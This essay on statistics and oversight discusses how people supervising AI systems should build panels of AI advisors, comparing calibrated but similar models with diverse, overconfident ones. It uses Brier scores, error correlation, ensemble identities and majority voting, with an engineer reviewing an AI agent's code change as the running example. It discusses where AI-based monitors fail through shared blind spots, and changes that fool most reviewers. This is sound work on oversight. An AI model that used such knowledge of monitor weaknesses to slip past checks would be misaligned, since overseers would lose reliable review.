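# When overseers should prefer diverse, opinionated AI advisors to calibrated ones

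## The question and its terms

People who build and run AI systems now routinely use other AI systems to check them. Language models grade test answers, filter training text, supply reward signals and watch the behaviour of deployed systems, because they are cheap, fast and available in quantity while human annotators are not (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). The overseer is the person or institution that must judge or decide with this help. An advisor is any AI system that gives an answer, a probability or an argument, and a panel is several advisors consulted on the same question. An overseer who assembles a panel wants members who are individually reliable and who make different mistakes, but cannot always have both.

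Suppose an AI agent that maintains a bank's payment software proposes a change to the code that handles refunds, and an engineer must approve or reject it. The engineer can consult either of two panels of five advisors. Each advisor states the probability that the change contains a serious fault.

The similar panel consists of five configurations of one strong model. All five put the probability of a fault at about 20%, and one in five of the past changes they put at 20% did turn out to be faulty. When one of them missed a fault, the other four usually missed it too. The varied panel consists of five models from different developers. Four put the probability at 5% and the fifth puts it at 95%. These advisors are overconfident, since about one in five of the changes they put at 5% turned out to be faulty, but they seldom miss the same fault.

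Five reports of 20% may carry little more information than one, because language models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine provided about two votes' worth of independent information. The lone 95% is harder to interpret, because it may be the only warning the engineer will get or a false alarm from a poor advisor.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

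An advisor is calibrated if, of the things it calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. To check this, an overseer sorts the advisor's past statements into bins of similar probability and compares the average stated probability in each bin with how often the events happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of statements in each bin, is the expected calibration error. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use ten bins to compute it for AI forecasters.

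Calibration is a property of an advisor's record, not of a single answer. It is also a weaker requirement than it seems. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, describe two extremes that are always perfectly calibrated. At one extreme, an advisor gives the true probability for each case, given everything visible in that case. At the other, an advisor ignores the case and always gives the overall frequency. The table below compares this second kind, the base-rate advisor, with two others on ten past changes, five of which were faulty.

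| Change | Outcome | Base-rate advisor | Sorting advisor | Overconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faulty | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | faulty | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | faulty | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | faulty | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | sound | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | faulty | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | sound | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 8 | sound | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 9 | sound | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | sound | 50% | 20% | 5% |
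| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The base-rate advisor gave each of ten changes a 50% chance of being faulty, and five were, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because an engineer who knew that half of all changes are faulty could give the same answers without opening a file. The sorting advisor is equally well calibrated, because four of the five changes it put at 80% were faulty and so was one of the five it put at 20%. It also has resolution, meaning that its probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

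The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, takes both properties into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives an example in which an agent put 80% on an event that then happened and scored (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, while the market price of 60% scored 0.16. An advisor gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

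In 1973 Allan Murphy, also working on weather forecasts, split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.25 in the table, and depends only on the cases. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the probability the advisor stated for a group of cases and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between the event's frequency in each group and the base rate. The frequencies in the sorting advisor's two groups each differ from the base rate by 0.3, so its resolution is 0.09 and its score is 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16. The overconfident advisor sorts the changes into the same two groups, so it has the same resolution, but its stated probabilities are off by 0.15 in each group. This raises its score by 0.0225, to just over 0.18.

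So the overconfident advisor beats the perfectly calibrated base-rate advisor. An overseer who has the overconfident advisor's record can also correct its forecasts by reading every 95% as 80% and every 5% as 20%. Relabelling can't make the base-rate advisor's forecasts more informative, because they are all 50%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply Murphy's split to groups of AI agents because two systems with equal Brier scores can fail in opposite ways. A developer who reports only a low calibration error hasn't shown that the system can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, which matters more. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that always gave the same value had a perfect expected calibration error but ranked answers no better than chance.

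In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each before attempting it. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time.

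The model's ranking was still useful. A randomly chosen solved problem had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above, and only five of the other 70. These estimates are rough because there were only nine successes. A forecaster who knew the true success rate and stated 10.3% for every problem would have scored about 0.09, far better than the model, but would have given a mathematician no reason to start with one problem rather than another.

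Overconfidence is easiest to handle on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94. Probabilities below 50% have negative log odds, so 20% has −1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If each of two unrelated tests would by itself move the engineer from 50% to 80%, both together give log odds of 2.77, or 94%. If the second test reruns the first, the probability should stay at 80%. Likewise, if five advisors start at 50% and all move to 20%, the combined probability should be well below 20% when their evidence is independent, but should stay at 20% when they all rely on the same evidence.

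Overconfidence makes stated log odds too extreme, and the overconfident advisor in the table states log odds about 2.1 times as large as its record warrants. People are much more overconfident than this on unfamiliar tasks. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a cell type that can indicate cancer. Before they saw any AI predictions, each one-unit increase in the log odds they stated corresponded to an increase of less than 0.3 in the log odds of the actual frequency. At that rate, a stated 90% corresponds to a true frequency of roughly 65%.

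### What "opinionated" can mean

People call an advisor "opinionated" when it commits firmly to a view, whether because it is overconfident, starts from an unusual prior, or is arguing a side. The reasons for wanting such an advisor differ in each case, and an argument for using an advocate may not justify using an overconfident advisor.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence studied in psychology: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. Excessive precision is the one that matters for a panel. An advisor with this fault states probabilities nearer 0 or 1 than its record warrants, but its views need not be unusual. A panel can therefore be opinionated without being diverse, as it would be if it consisted of five copies of one overconfident model.

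The argument for having overconfident members comes from the study of herds. When people can see what others have chosen, many follow, and the group never learns what they knew privately. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, show that overconfident individuals help because they ignore the herd and their actions reveal their private information. They also make more mistakes and fail more often, so a group does best with only a certain proportion of them. If the engineer questions each advisor separately and none sees another's answer, there is no herd to resist, so the argument doesn't apply and an advisor's excess certainty does harm without any benefit.

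A prior is the probability an advisor holds before it looks at the evidence on a particular case. Suppose one advisor expects half of all changes to be faulty, another expects a fifth, and both weigh the evidence on the refund code correctly. If the first concludes that the code is 80% likely to be faulty, the second will conclude 50%. A difference in priors shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the evidence, whereas overconfidence multiplies them by a factor greater than one. An advisor with an unusual prior may therefore be quite modest in its statements, and may even be right when the usual prior is wrong.

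One might want such an advisor for the new ideas it brings. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) set that benefit aside and ask whether difference of opinion has value without it. In their model, a decision-maker consults an advisor who wants the same outcome but holds a different prior. The advisor can do burdensome work to find evidence, and can then reveal or withhold it but cannot falsify it. If the amount of work is fixed, the decision-maker does better with a like-minded advisor, because one who disagrees will sometimes withhold evidence unfavorable to their own view. If the advisor chooses how hard to work, disagreement gives them two reasons to work harder: they want to persuade the decision-maker, and they know that reporting no evidence will look like concealment. When the difference of opinion is small, the gain in effort outweighs the negligible loss from withholding,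 so the best advisor disagrees at least a little. This result depends on the work being burdensome to the advisor and on the wish to persuade making them work harder.

An advisor argues a side when the overseer has told it to make the best case against the change, or when it stands to gain from a rejection. Calibration hardly applies to such an advisor. If it was told to attack the change, a figure of 95% reflects that instruction, just as a defence lawyer's closing speech reflects the lawyer's role and is not a forecast of the defendant's innocence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the classic economic argument for dividing an inquiry between agents who each defend one cause. The benefit is the evidence they find, which somebody else must then weigh.

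### Different answers and different errors

A panel whose members often disagree looks diverse. The protection the engineer needs is more specific: when one advisor passes a faulty change, another should object. Error correlation, written ρ, expresses how far two advisors tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faulty changes that the two advisors pass, Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both pass as

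p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two advisors each pass 20% of faulty changes and their errors are unrelated, both will pass 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, both pass 12%. With a correlation of 1, both pass 20%, so the second advisor catches nothing the first missed. The result also depends on each advisor's own error rate. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse checker may have a lower error correlation (ρ) but a higher error rate (p), so the share of faulty changes that both pass may not fall.

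How often two advisors disagree is a poor guide to ρ, partly because the rate depends on their accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formula by which two advisors with unrelated errors, each right 90% of the time, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of items. If each is right half the time, the figure is 50%. A weak panel therefore looks more diverse than a strong one, even when errors are unrelated in both. Converting probabilities into verdicts distorts the measure further. Goel and colleagues note that models at 49% and 51% give opposite verdicts despite nearly identical probabilities, while models at 51% and 99% give the same verdict despite very different ones.

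Differences in what advisors write can also mislead, since two advisors can write quite different reviews of the refund code and overlook the same line. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how far apart pairs of models were in meaning, using 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and counted how often the same pairs chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated families of benchmark. They also estimated how differently the two models in each pair construct their text, based on how well their responses compress together. With that estimate held fixed, greater distance in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

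Agreement is also ambiguous, since good advisors agree whenever they are all correct. Advisors can also share an error without sharing a blind spot. If the fault depends on something that no advisor could have seen, all five will miss it, and choosing a better panel would not have helped.

### Four kinds of panel

Calibration and error correlation are separate properties, so a panel can have either without the other.

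| | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | Each figure can be taken at face value, but extra advisors add little and a common blind spot goes unnoticed | Each figure can be taken at face value and each advisor adds evidence |
| **Not calibrated** | The same unsound figure comes back several times | The figures need correcting, but one advisor often catches what another misses |

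The engineer's similar panel belongs in the top left cell and the varied panel in the bottom right. A fair comparison also has to consider resolution, which the table leaves out, because five advisors who always report the base rate belong in the top left too. They are perfectly calibrated, and on any given case they are all off by the same amount.

An overseer who can get calibrated advisors that make different errors should use them, and with some work this is often possible. An engineer with records of several hundred past changes and their outcomes can recalibrate each member of the varied panel while preserving the differences between them. Wu and Gales show that averaging calibrated advisors can produce an uncalibrated answer, so the engineer still needs to check the combined figure. Alternatively, the engineer can start with the similar panel and replace some of its members with equally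 good models that fail on different cases, if such models exist.

The hard choice arises only when an overseer cannot get advisors who are both calibrated and different. Sometimes there are too few relevant outcomes. A fault in refund code may take a year to surface, and an advisor's record on routine changes may be no guide to its reliability on an unusual one, so the engineer has nothing to recalibrate against. In other cases, suitable advisors are scarce. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An overseer who selects the best individual models may therefore be selecting for shared mistakes, while one who insists on difference may have to accept weaker advisors, and recalibration cannot fix their lack of resolution. The engineer then has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept from each advisor so that the five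 share fewer mistakes.

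## How much individual error can diversity offset?

The simplest way to combine several numerical answers is to average them. Averaging the varied panel's five probabilities (four of 5% and one of 95%) gives the engineer 23%. The average's accuracy depends on how wrong the individual advisors are and how much they differ, and a little algebra shows how.

### Spread and error

In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the connection for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of numbers. Call advisor i's answer qᵢ, the panel's average m and the truth y. Each advisor's error has two parts:

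qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − m)² + 2(qᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now take the average over all the advisors. The middle term vanishes, because the differences between a set of answers and their own average always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity identity:

(m − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − m)²

The panel's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their answers around the panel's average. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity.

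Suppose three advisors put the probability of a fault at 30%, 60% and 90%, and the change turns out to be faulty, so y = 1. Their squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22. The panel's average forecast is 60%, and the advisors' squared distances from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.06. By the identity, the panel's squared error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which matches the direct calculation, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

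The spread cannot be negative, so the averaged answer always does at least as well as the members do on average. It can still do much worse than the best member. In the example, the advisor who said 90% scored 0.01.

Because the identity subtracts the spread, more disagreement reduces a panel's error as long as its members do not get worse individually. Krogh and Vedelsby attached the same condition when they wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" That condition is hard to meet. The table compares three panels on the same faulty change.

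| Advisors' probabilities | Average member error | Spread | Panel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 0.220 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| 20%, 60%, 100% | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.160 |

All three panels average 60%, so their averages have the same error. Moving the outer advisors further apart increased the spread, but it increased the average member's error by exactly as much, so an overseer gains nothing by making advisors bolder in opposite directions.

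Krogh and Vedelsby ran into this trade-off in their own experiment. They trained five networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples, withholding a different set of examples from each network to make them differ. They expected the extra disagreement to outweigh the harm from training on less data. With 40 examples withheld from each network, the group's error was the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

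In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained one group of small neural networks and one of larger ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but their group performed worse because the larger networks were so much better individually. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should treat diversity as one side of a trade-off and not try to maximise it.

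The identity also holds for many scores other than squared error, provided that the panel combines its answers in the way that matches the score. For the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, the panel should average log odds. Two advisors at 70% and 97% then combine to about 90%, whereas a plain average gives 83.5%.

The engineer can calculate the spread before anyone knows whether the change is faulty. For the varied panel it is 0.13. Since the panel's squared error can't be less than zero, its members' average squared error must be at least 0.13 whatever the outcome. Wide disagreement therefore means that some advisors are badly wrong, but the engineer can't infer from close agreement that they are right, because five identical answers have no spread and may all be wrong.

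### Correlation and the size of the panel

The identity describes one question at a time, but an overseer choosing a panel needs to know what error to expect over many questions. An advisor's error here is the gap between its stated probability and the probability that the visible evidence justifies. Chance adds the same amount to every panel's Brier score, so it does not affect the comparison.

Suppose each advisor's error is a bias b, which is the same for every advisor and question, plus a part that varies across questions with mean zero and variance v. Let ρ now be the correlation between the varying parts of any two advisors' errors, so that it reflects how far off their answers are and not only whether their verdicts are right or wrong.

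When the overseer averages k advisors, the bias stays at b. The sum of the changing parts has a variance made up of k individual variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The expected squared error of the panel is therefore

b² + v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding advisors shrinks only the last term, (1 − ρ)/k. An error of b² + vρ remains however many advisors the overseer consults. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express the same limit as an effective number of advisors, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the correlation stays constant as the panel grows, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand advisors carry less information than two independent ones.

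In this example, each advisor in the engineer's similar panel has an error variance of 0.04, so its probabilities are typically about 20 percentage points off, and the correlation between advisors' errors is 0.6. In the varied panel, the variance is 0.09, so the typical error is about 30 points, and the correlation is 0.1. The table shows the expected squared error of each panel, and of a varied panel whose members also share a bias of 0.1.

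| Advisors | Similar panel | Varied panel | Varied panel with a shared bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 3 | 0.0293 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 5 | 0.0272 | 0.0252 | 0.0352 |
| 10 | 0.0256 | 0.0171 | 0.0271 |
| No limit | 0.0240 | 0.0090 | 0.0190 |

The similar panel is more accurate with three advisors, but the varied panel is more accurate with five, even though each of its members has more than twice the error variance. By the formula, at these correlations, the varied panel is more accurate as long as its members' error variance is less than 1.8 times that of the similar panel's members with three advisors, 2.4 times with five, and 3.4 times with ten. However many advisors there are, this limit never exceeds 6, the ratio of the two correlations (0.6 divided by 0.1).

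*Optimal Forecasting Groups* reaches a similar conclusion for groups drawn from several types of forecaster, where forecasters of the same type are equally accurate and make similar errors. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate. Wood and colleagues observed such a crossover when they compared random forests, which add extra randomness to each decision tree, with another way of building a group of trees. The trees in the random forest were individually less reliable but differed more from one another. The random forest did worse than the other method with few trees but better with many.

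The varied panel's lead at five advisors would disappear if the panel's correlation were 0.13 instead of 0.1, and above about 0.27 no number of advisors would bring it back. Few overseers can measure a correlation that precisely, and correlations among language models are often much higher. Kohli's panel of nine judges, for example, was worth about two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula for the effective number.

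A modest shared bias also reverses the result. If all the varied advisors put the probability of a fault ten points too low, perhaps because they learned from code in which refunds rarely went wrong, this adds 0.01 to the error of a panel of any size. The varied panel then needs 14 advisors to beat the similar one. Biases do less harm when they point in different directions. If half the advisors are ten points too low and the other half ten points too high, the panel's average has no bias. Wood and colleagues show that this cancellation requires models that differ systematically, for example in their architecture. Retraining one kind of model on different samples of data leaves the bias unchanged.

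The formula has no term for calibration. An advisor with a low v is accurate, meaning its probabilities stay close to what the evidence justifies, but a calibrated advisor may not be accurate in this sense. If the evidence on the ten changes in the earlier table justified exactly the probabilities the sorting advisor stated, the calibrated base-rate advisor was off by 30 points every time. Its mean squared error was then 0.09, as high as a varied panel member's, while the overconfident advisor's was only 0.0225.

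An overseer therefore cannot assume that the similar panel has the lower variance just because it is calibrated. Overconfidence adds to an advisor's error, and when several advisors are overconfident about the same cases, it also makes their errors more correlated. But it is often the easiest part of the error to remove, either by recalibrating each advisor or by adjusting the pooled answer, which may need to be made more extreme.

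### Which advisors earn a place

The formula assumes that all advisors are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated. An overseer deciding whether to add another advisor has to consider how that advisor's errors correlate with those of the advisors already chosen.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) study this question for human judges. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than one member picked at random, even if the pick favours skilled members. The members may be biased, and their errors may be correlated in any way. They find that a crowd improves most on its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. Independence, which many accounts of crowd wisdom treat as the ideal, is second best. They compare the crowd to an investment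 portfolio, in which an asset with a poor average return can be worth holding if it does well when the others do badly.

Suppose the engineer has one advisor with an error variance of 0.04 and wants to add a second. An equally accurate candidate whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first advisor's would reduce the variance of their average to 0.032. A weaker candidate, with a variance of 0.09 and errors uncorrelated with the first advisor's, would reduce it to 0.0325, so the accurate candidate is slightly better. If the weaker candidate's errors instead had a correlation of −0.5 with the first advisor's, the variance would fall to 0.0175, and the weaker candidate would be a much better choice.

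Negative correlations between advisors' errors are hard to achieve. If every pair in a panel of k advisors has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), because the variance of the average would otherwise be negative. For five advisors, the limit is −0.25. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note that forecasters would like their component forecasts to fall on opposite sides of the truth. This rarely happens, because the forecasts usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods.

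Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd "wise" when it has an advantage over its own members, but that advantage can be large because the members judge poorly. They re-analysed an experiment in which researchers had deliberately biased people's sports predictions, and found that the crowd still beat its members although it was not particularly accurate. An overseer wants the most accurate panel, not the one that improves most on its members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) study how to compose such a panel in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, and find that for large groups, accuracy and diversity trade off linearly, so that a fixed gain in one makes up for a fixed loss in the other.

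An overseer can also keep a weak advisor and give it less weight. If the weaker, unrelated candidate counts for 31% of the average and the original advisor for 69%, the variance of the result is 0.028, lower than the 0.032 from adding the accurate candidate. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to find such weights for two forecasts, and later work extended the method to any number. The calculation needs the variance of each forecaster's errors and the covariance of each pair. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the best weight for an advisor can be zero, either because its answers are poor or because they add too little to the other advisors' answers.

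In practice, estimated weights often do worse than a plain average, which Wang and colleagues describe as an unsolved puzzle in forecasting. One explanation is that overseers have to estimate the variances and covariances from limited records, and mistakes in these estimates can add more error to the combined forecast than weighting removes. Elliott and Liao (2025) find that under realistic conditions the gain from optimal weights is often small, and when it is large, the best approach is to discard some forecasts and average the others. For an overseer with a few hundred past cases, this suggests choosing which advisors to include and then weighting them equally.

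Overseers should choose AI advisors by their records of past accuracy. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds (2012)* notes that people who try to spot the experts in a group often go by misleading signs such as confidence and talkativeness. An overseer who picks AI advisors by how sure they sound would make the same mistake.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested how to compose a panel of AI forecasters. They had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting. They then scored all 101 ways to make up a panel of five forecasts with at most three from any one model.

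The best panel took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues measured each model's contribution by how much the score fell when they excluded it and chose the best panel from the remaining models. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points and excluding the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it contributed most because its forecasts were less like those of the others.

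The five models' individual scores were within a few points of one another, so choosing a less typical model sacrificed little accuracy. The experiment does not show whether an overseer should add a much weaker one. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best panel on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which tends to overstate the winner's performance, and they treat the ranking of the members as more reliable than the size of the differences.

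### Majority votes

Advisors often give verdicts without probabilities, and the overseer then counts votes. The best-known argument for counting votes comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and adding voters pushes its accuracy toward zero.

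If three voters are each right independently with probability p, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, 68.3% with five and about 98% with 101.

The improvement depends on the voters making independent errors. If they always make the same mistakes, a majority of any size is right exactly as often as one voter. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example close to this extreme. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily calls to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three gave a call on the same stock, they nearly always all recommended buying. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

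Advisors' errors can be correlated even when no advisor influences another, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 60% of code changes are ordinary and 40% are deceptive. Each advisor judges ordinary changes correctly 90% of the time and deceptive ones only 40% of the time, and the advisors' errors are independent within each kind of change. The table shows how often a majority is right.

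| Voters | Ordinary changes | Deceptive changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 71.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The majority of five advisors is right 72% of the time, although an overseer who knew only that each was right 70% of the time, and assumed independence, would expect 84%. Adding more voters lowers the majority's accuracy, eventually below that of a single advisor, because a larger group is more reliably wrong about the deceptive changes. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos make this argument for human committees in a 2018 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). Most questions a committee faces are easy, but a few fool most of its members, and under those conditions smaller groups can beat both larger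 groups and individuals.

The ambiguity identity guarantees that an average of probabilities, scored by squared error, does no worse than a typical member. Votes have no such guarantee. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers count only as right or wrong, nobody can work out the benefit of disagreement without knowing the correct answer, whatever rule the panel uses to combine its verdicts. The engineer should therefore ask for probabilities when advisors can give them. If four advisors are at 5% and one is at 95%, a vote produces a verdict of "sound" and the engineer cannot tell that anyone objected strongly, whereas the average of 23% at least reflects the objection.

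### Can diversity beat ability?

Besides averaging or voting on judgments of the same question, groups can search for things, such as a cheaper design or a fault in a program. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claim that a randomly selected team of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers. They argue that the best performers in a large pool tend to be similar, and that this similarity hurts their team more than their ability helps it.

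Hong and Page support the claim with a simulation and a theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson re-examined both in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In the simulation, 2,000 positions lie in a circle, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest value. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It checks the position ahead by its first step size and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with its second and third, repeating the cycle until no step reaches a higher value. There are 6,840 such lists. Hong and Page found that ten chosen at random did better together than the ten that were best individually.

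The theorem assumes that every problem solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, that another can always find an improvement when one is stuck, and that copies of the same problem solver achieve no more together than one does alone. Thompson illustrates the proof with a pool of six problem solvers. If an organiser draws 50 at random from the pool, allowing repeats, the team will almost certainly include all six and so will always reach the best solution. If the organiser instead draws 10,000 and keeps the best 50, the team will almost certainly consist of 50 copies of the best problem solver and will sometimes get stuck.

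Thompson gives a small counterexample, with two solutions of equal value, to the theorem as Hong and Page stated it. Requiring all values to differ repairs the proof. Thompson's more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it shows only that a team containing everybody beats many copies of one member. It also does not apply to the simulation, which does not meet its assumptions, or to hiring, since an employer cannot hire copies of one applicant.

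Thompson also reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. Hong and Page measured the diversity of a pair by comparing the two members' lists position by position. When Thompson assembled teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure, every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

This is stronger evidence against the measure than against diversity. By Hong and Page's measure, the lists (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) are as different as two lists can be, although they contain the same step sizes. Thompson's ten best performers included both lists and (6, 10, 17), and all ten together used only ten different step sizes. A sample random team used 19 of the possible 20. The random team may have done better because it could try more step sizes, a form of diversity that the measure doesn't count.

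*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, dismisses the mathematical criticisms as wrong, misleading or irrelevant and argues that they reflect a poor understanding of how social scientists use mathematics, but it accepts that Thompson's discussion of randomness is valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* takes a position between the two. It replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. That seems the fairest verdict, and an overseer should not cite the simulation as proof that a panel of weaker advisors will outperform stronger ones.

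The theorem is more useful as a list of conditions to check, some of which fit AI advisors better than people. Thompson objects that ten people painting a house would divide the work, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of one language model behave more like the algorithms than like the people. Aitchison and colleagues note that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what a forecast from an equally good but different model would add. The condition that some advisor can always find an improvement is less realistic, because it fails wherever all the advisors share a blind spot.

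The theorem also assumes that a problem solver never moves to a worse solution, so a weak member cannot spoil what the others have found. That assumption is realistic when the overseer can check each contribution. Suppose the engineer asks five reviewers to look for faults and accepts a fault only if the reviewer supplies a test that the code fails. If each reviewer finds 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 1%. Five near-copies of a better reviewer, who each find 80% of faults but miss mostly the same ones, still miss almost 20% together. When the reviewers can only state probabilities, the weaker reviewers' errors enter the average, and the limits from the panel error formula apply.

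Even with a reliable check, the members must be able to find something. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability mattered more for difficult technical and mathematical problems. If the faults are so subtle that each of the five varied reviewers finds only 5% of them, the group finds 23%, so the engineer would do better with one reviewer who finds half.

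## Calibrate each advisor or the combined answer?

The engineer needs one calibrated figure from the panel. Calibrating each advisor does not guarantee this, because the average of calibrated advisors' estimates is usually too cautious. The engineer can correct the average or use advisors who overstate their evidence. Both methods can give the same answer, but a correction is easier to change if the advisors turn out to rely on the same evidence.

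### Two reports of 80%

Suppose two advisors each start by giving a change a 50% chance of being faulty. One reads the code and the other reads the test logs. Their evidence is independent in that, if the engineer already knew whether the change was faulty, one advisor's findings wouldn't help predict the other's. Both are calibrated, and both now put the chance of a fault at 80%.

As with the two unrelated tests described earlier, the two reports' odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the right answer is 94%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) contrasts this figure with the average, which is 80%.

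Now suppose each advisor doubles its log odds. Given the same evidence as before, each states odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and their average of 94% is correct. But if both advisors had read the same test log, the calibrated pair's average of 80% would be correct, and the overconfident pair's 94% would mislead the engineer.

To measure how much this hurts accuracy over many changes, suppose that half of all changes are faulty and that each advisor's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. The calibrated advisors always give a probability of 80% or 20%, and the overconfident ones give 94% or 6%. If their evidence is independent, two advisors agree on 68% of changes and are right about 94% of those. On the other 32%, they disagree and their evidence cancels out. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

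| | Calibrated advisors | Overconfident advisors |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 0.160 | 0.180 |
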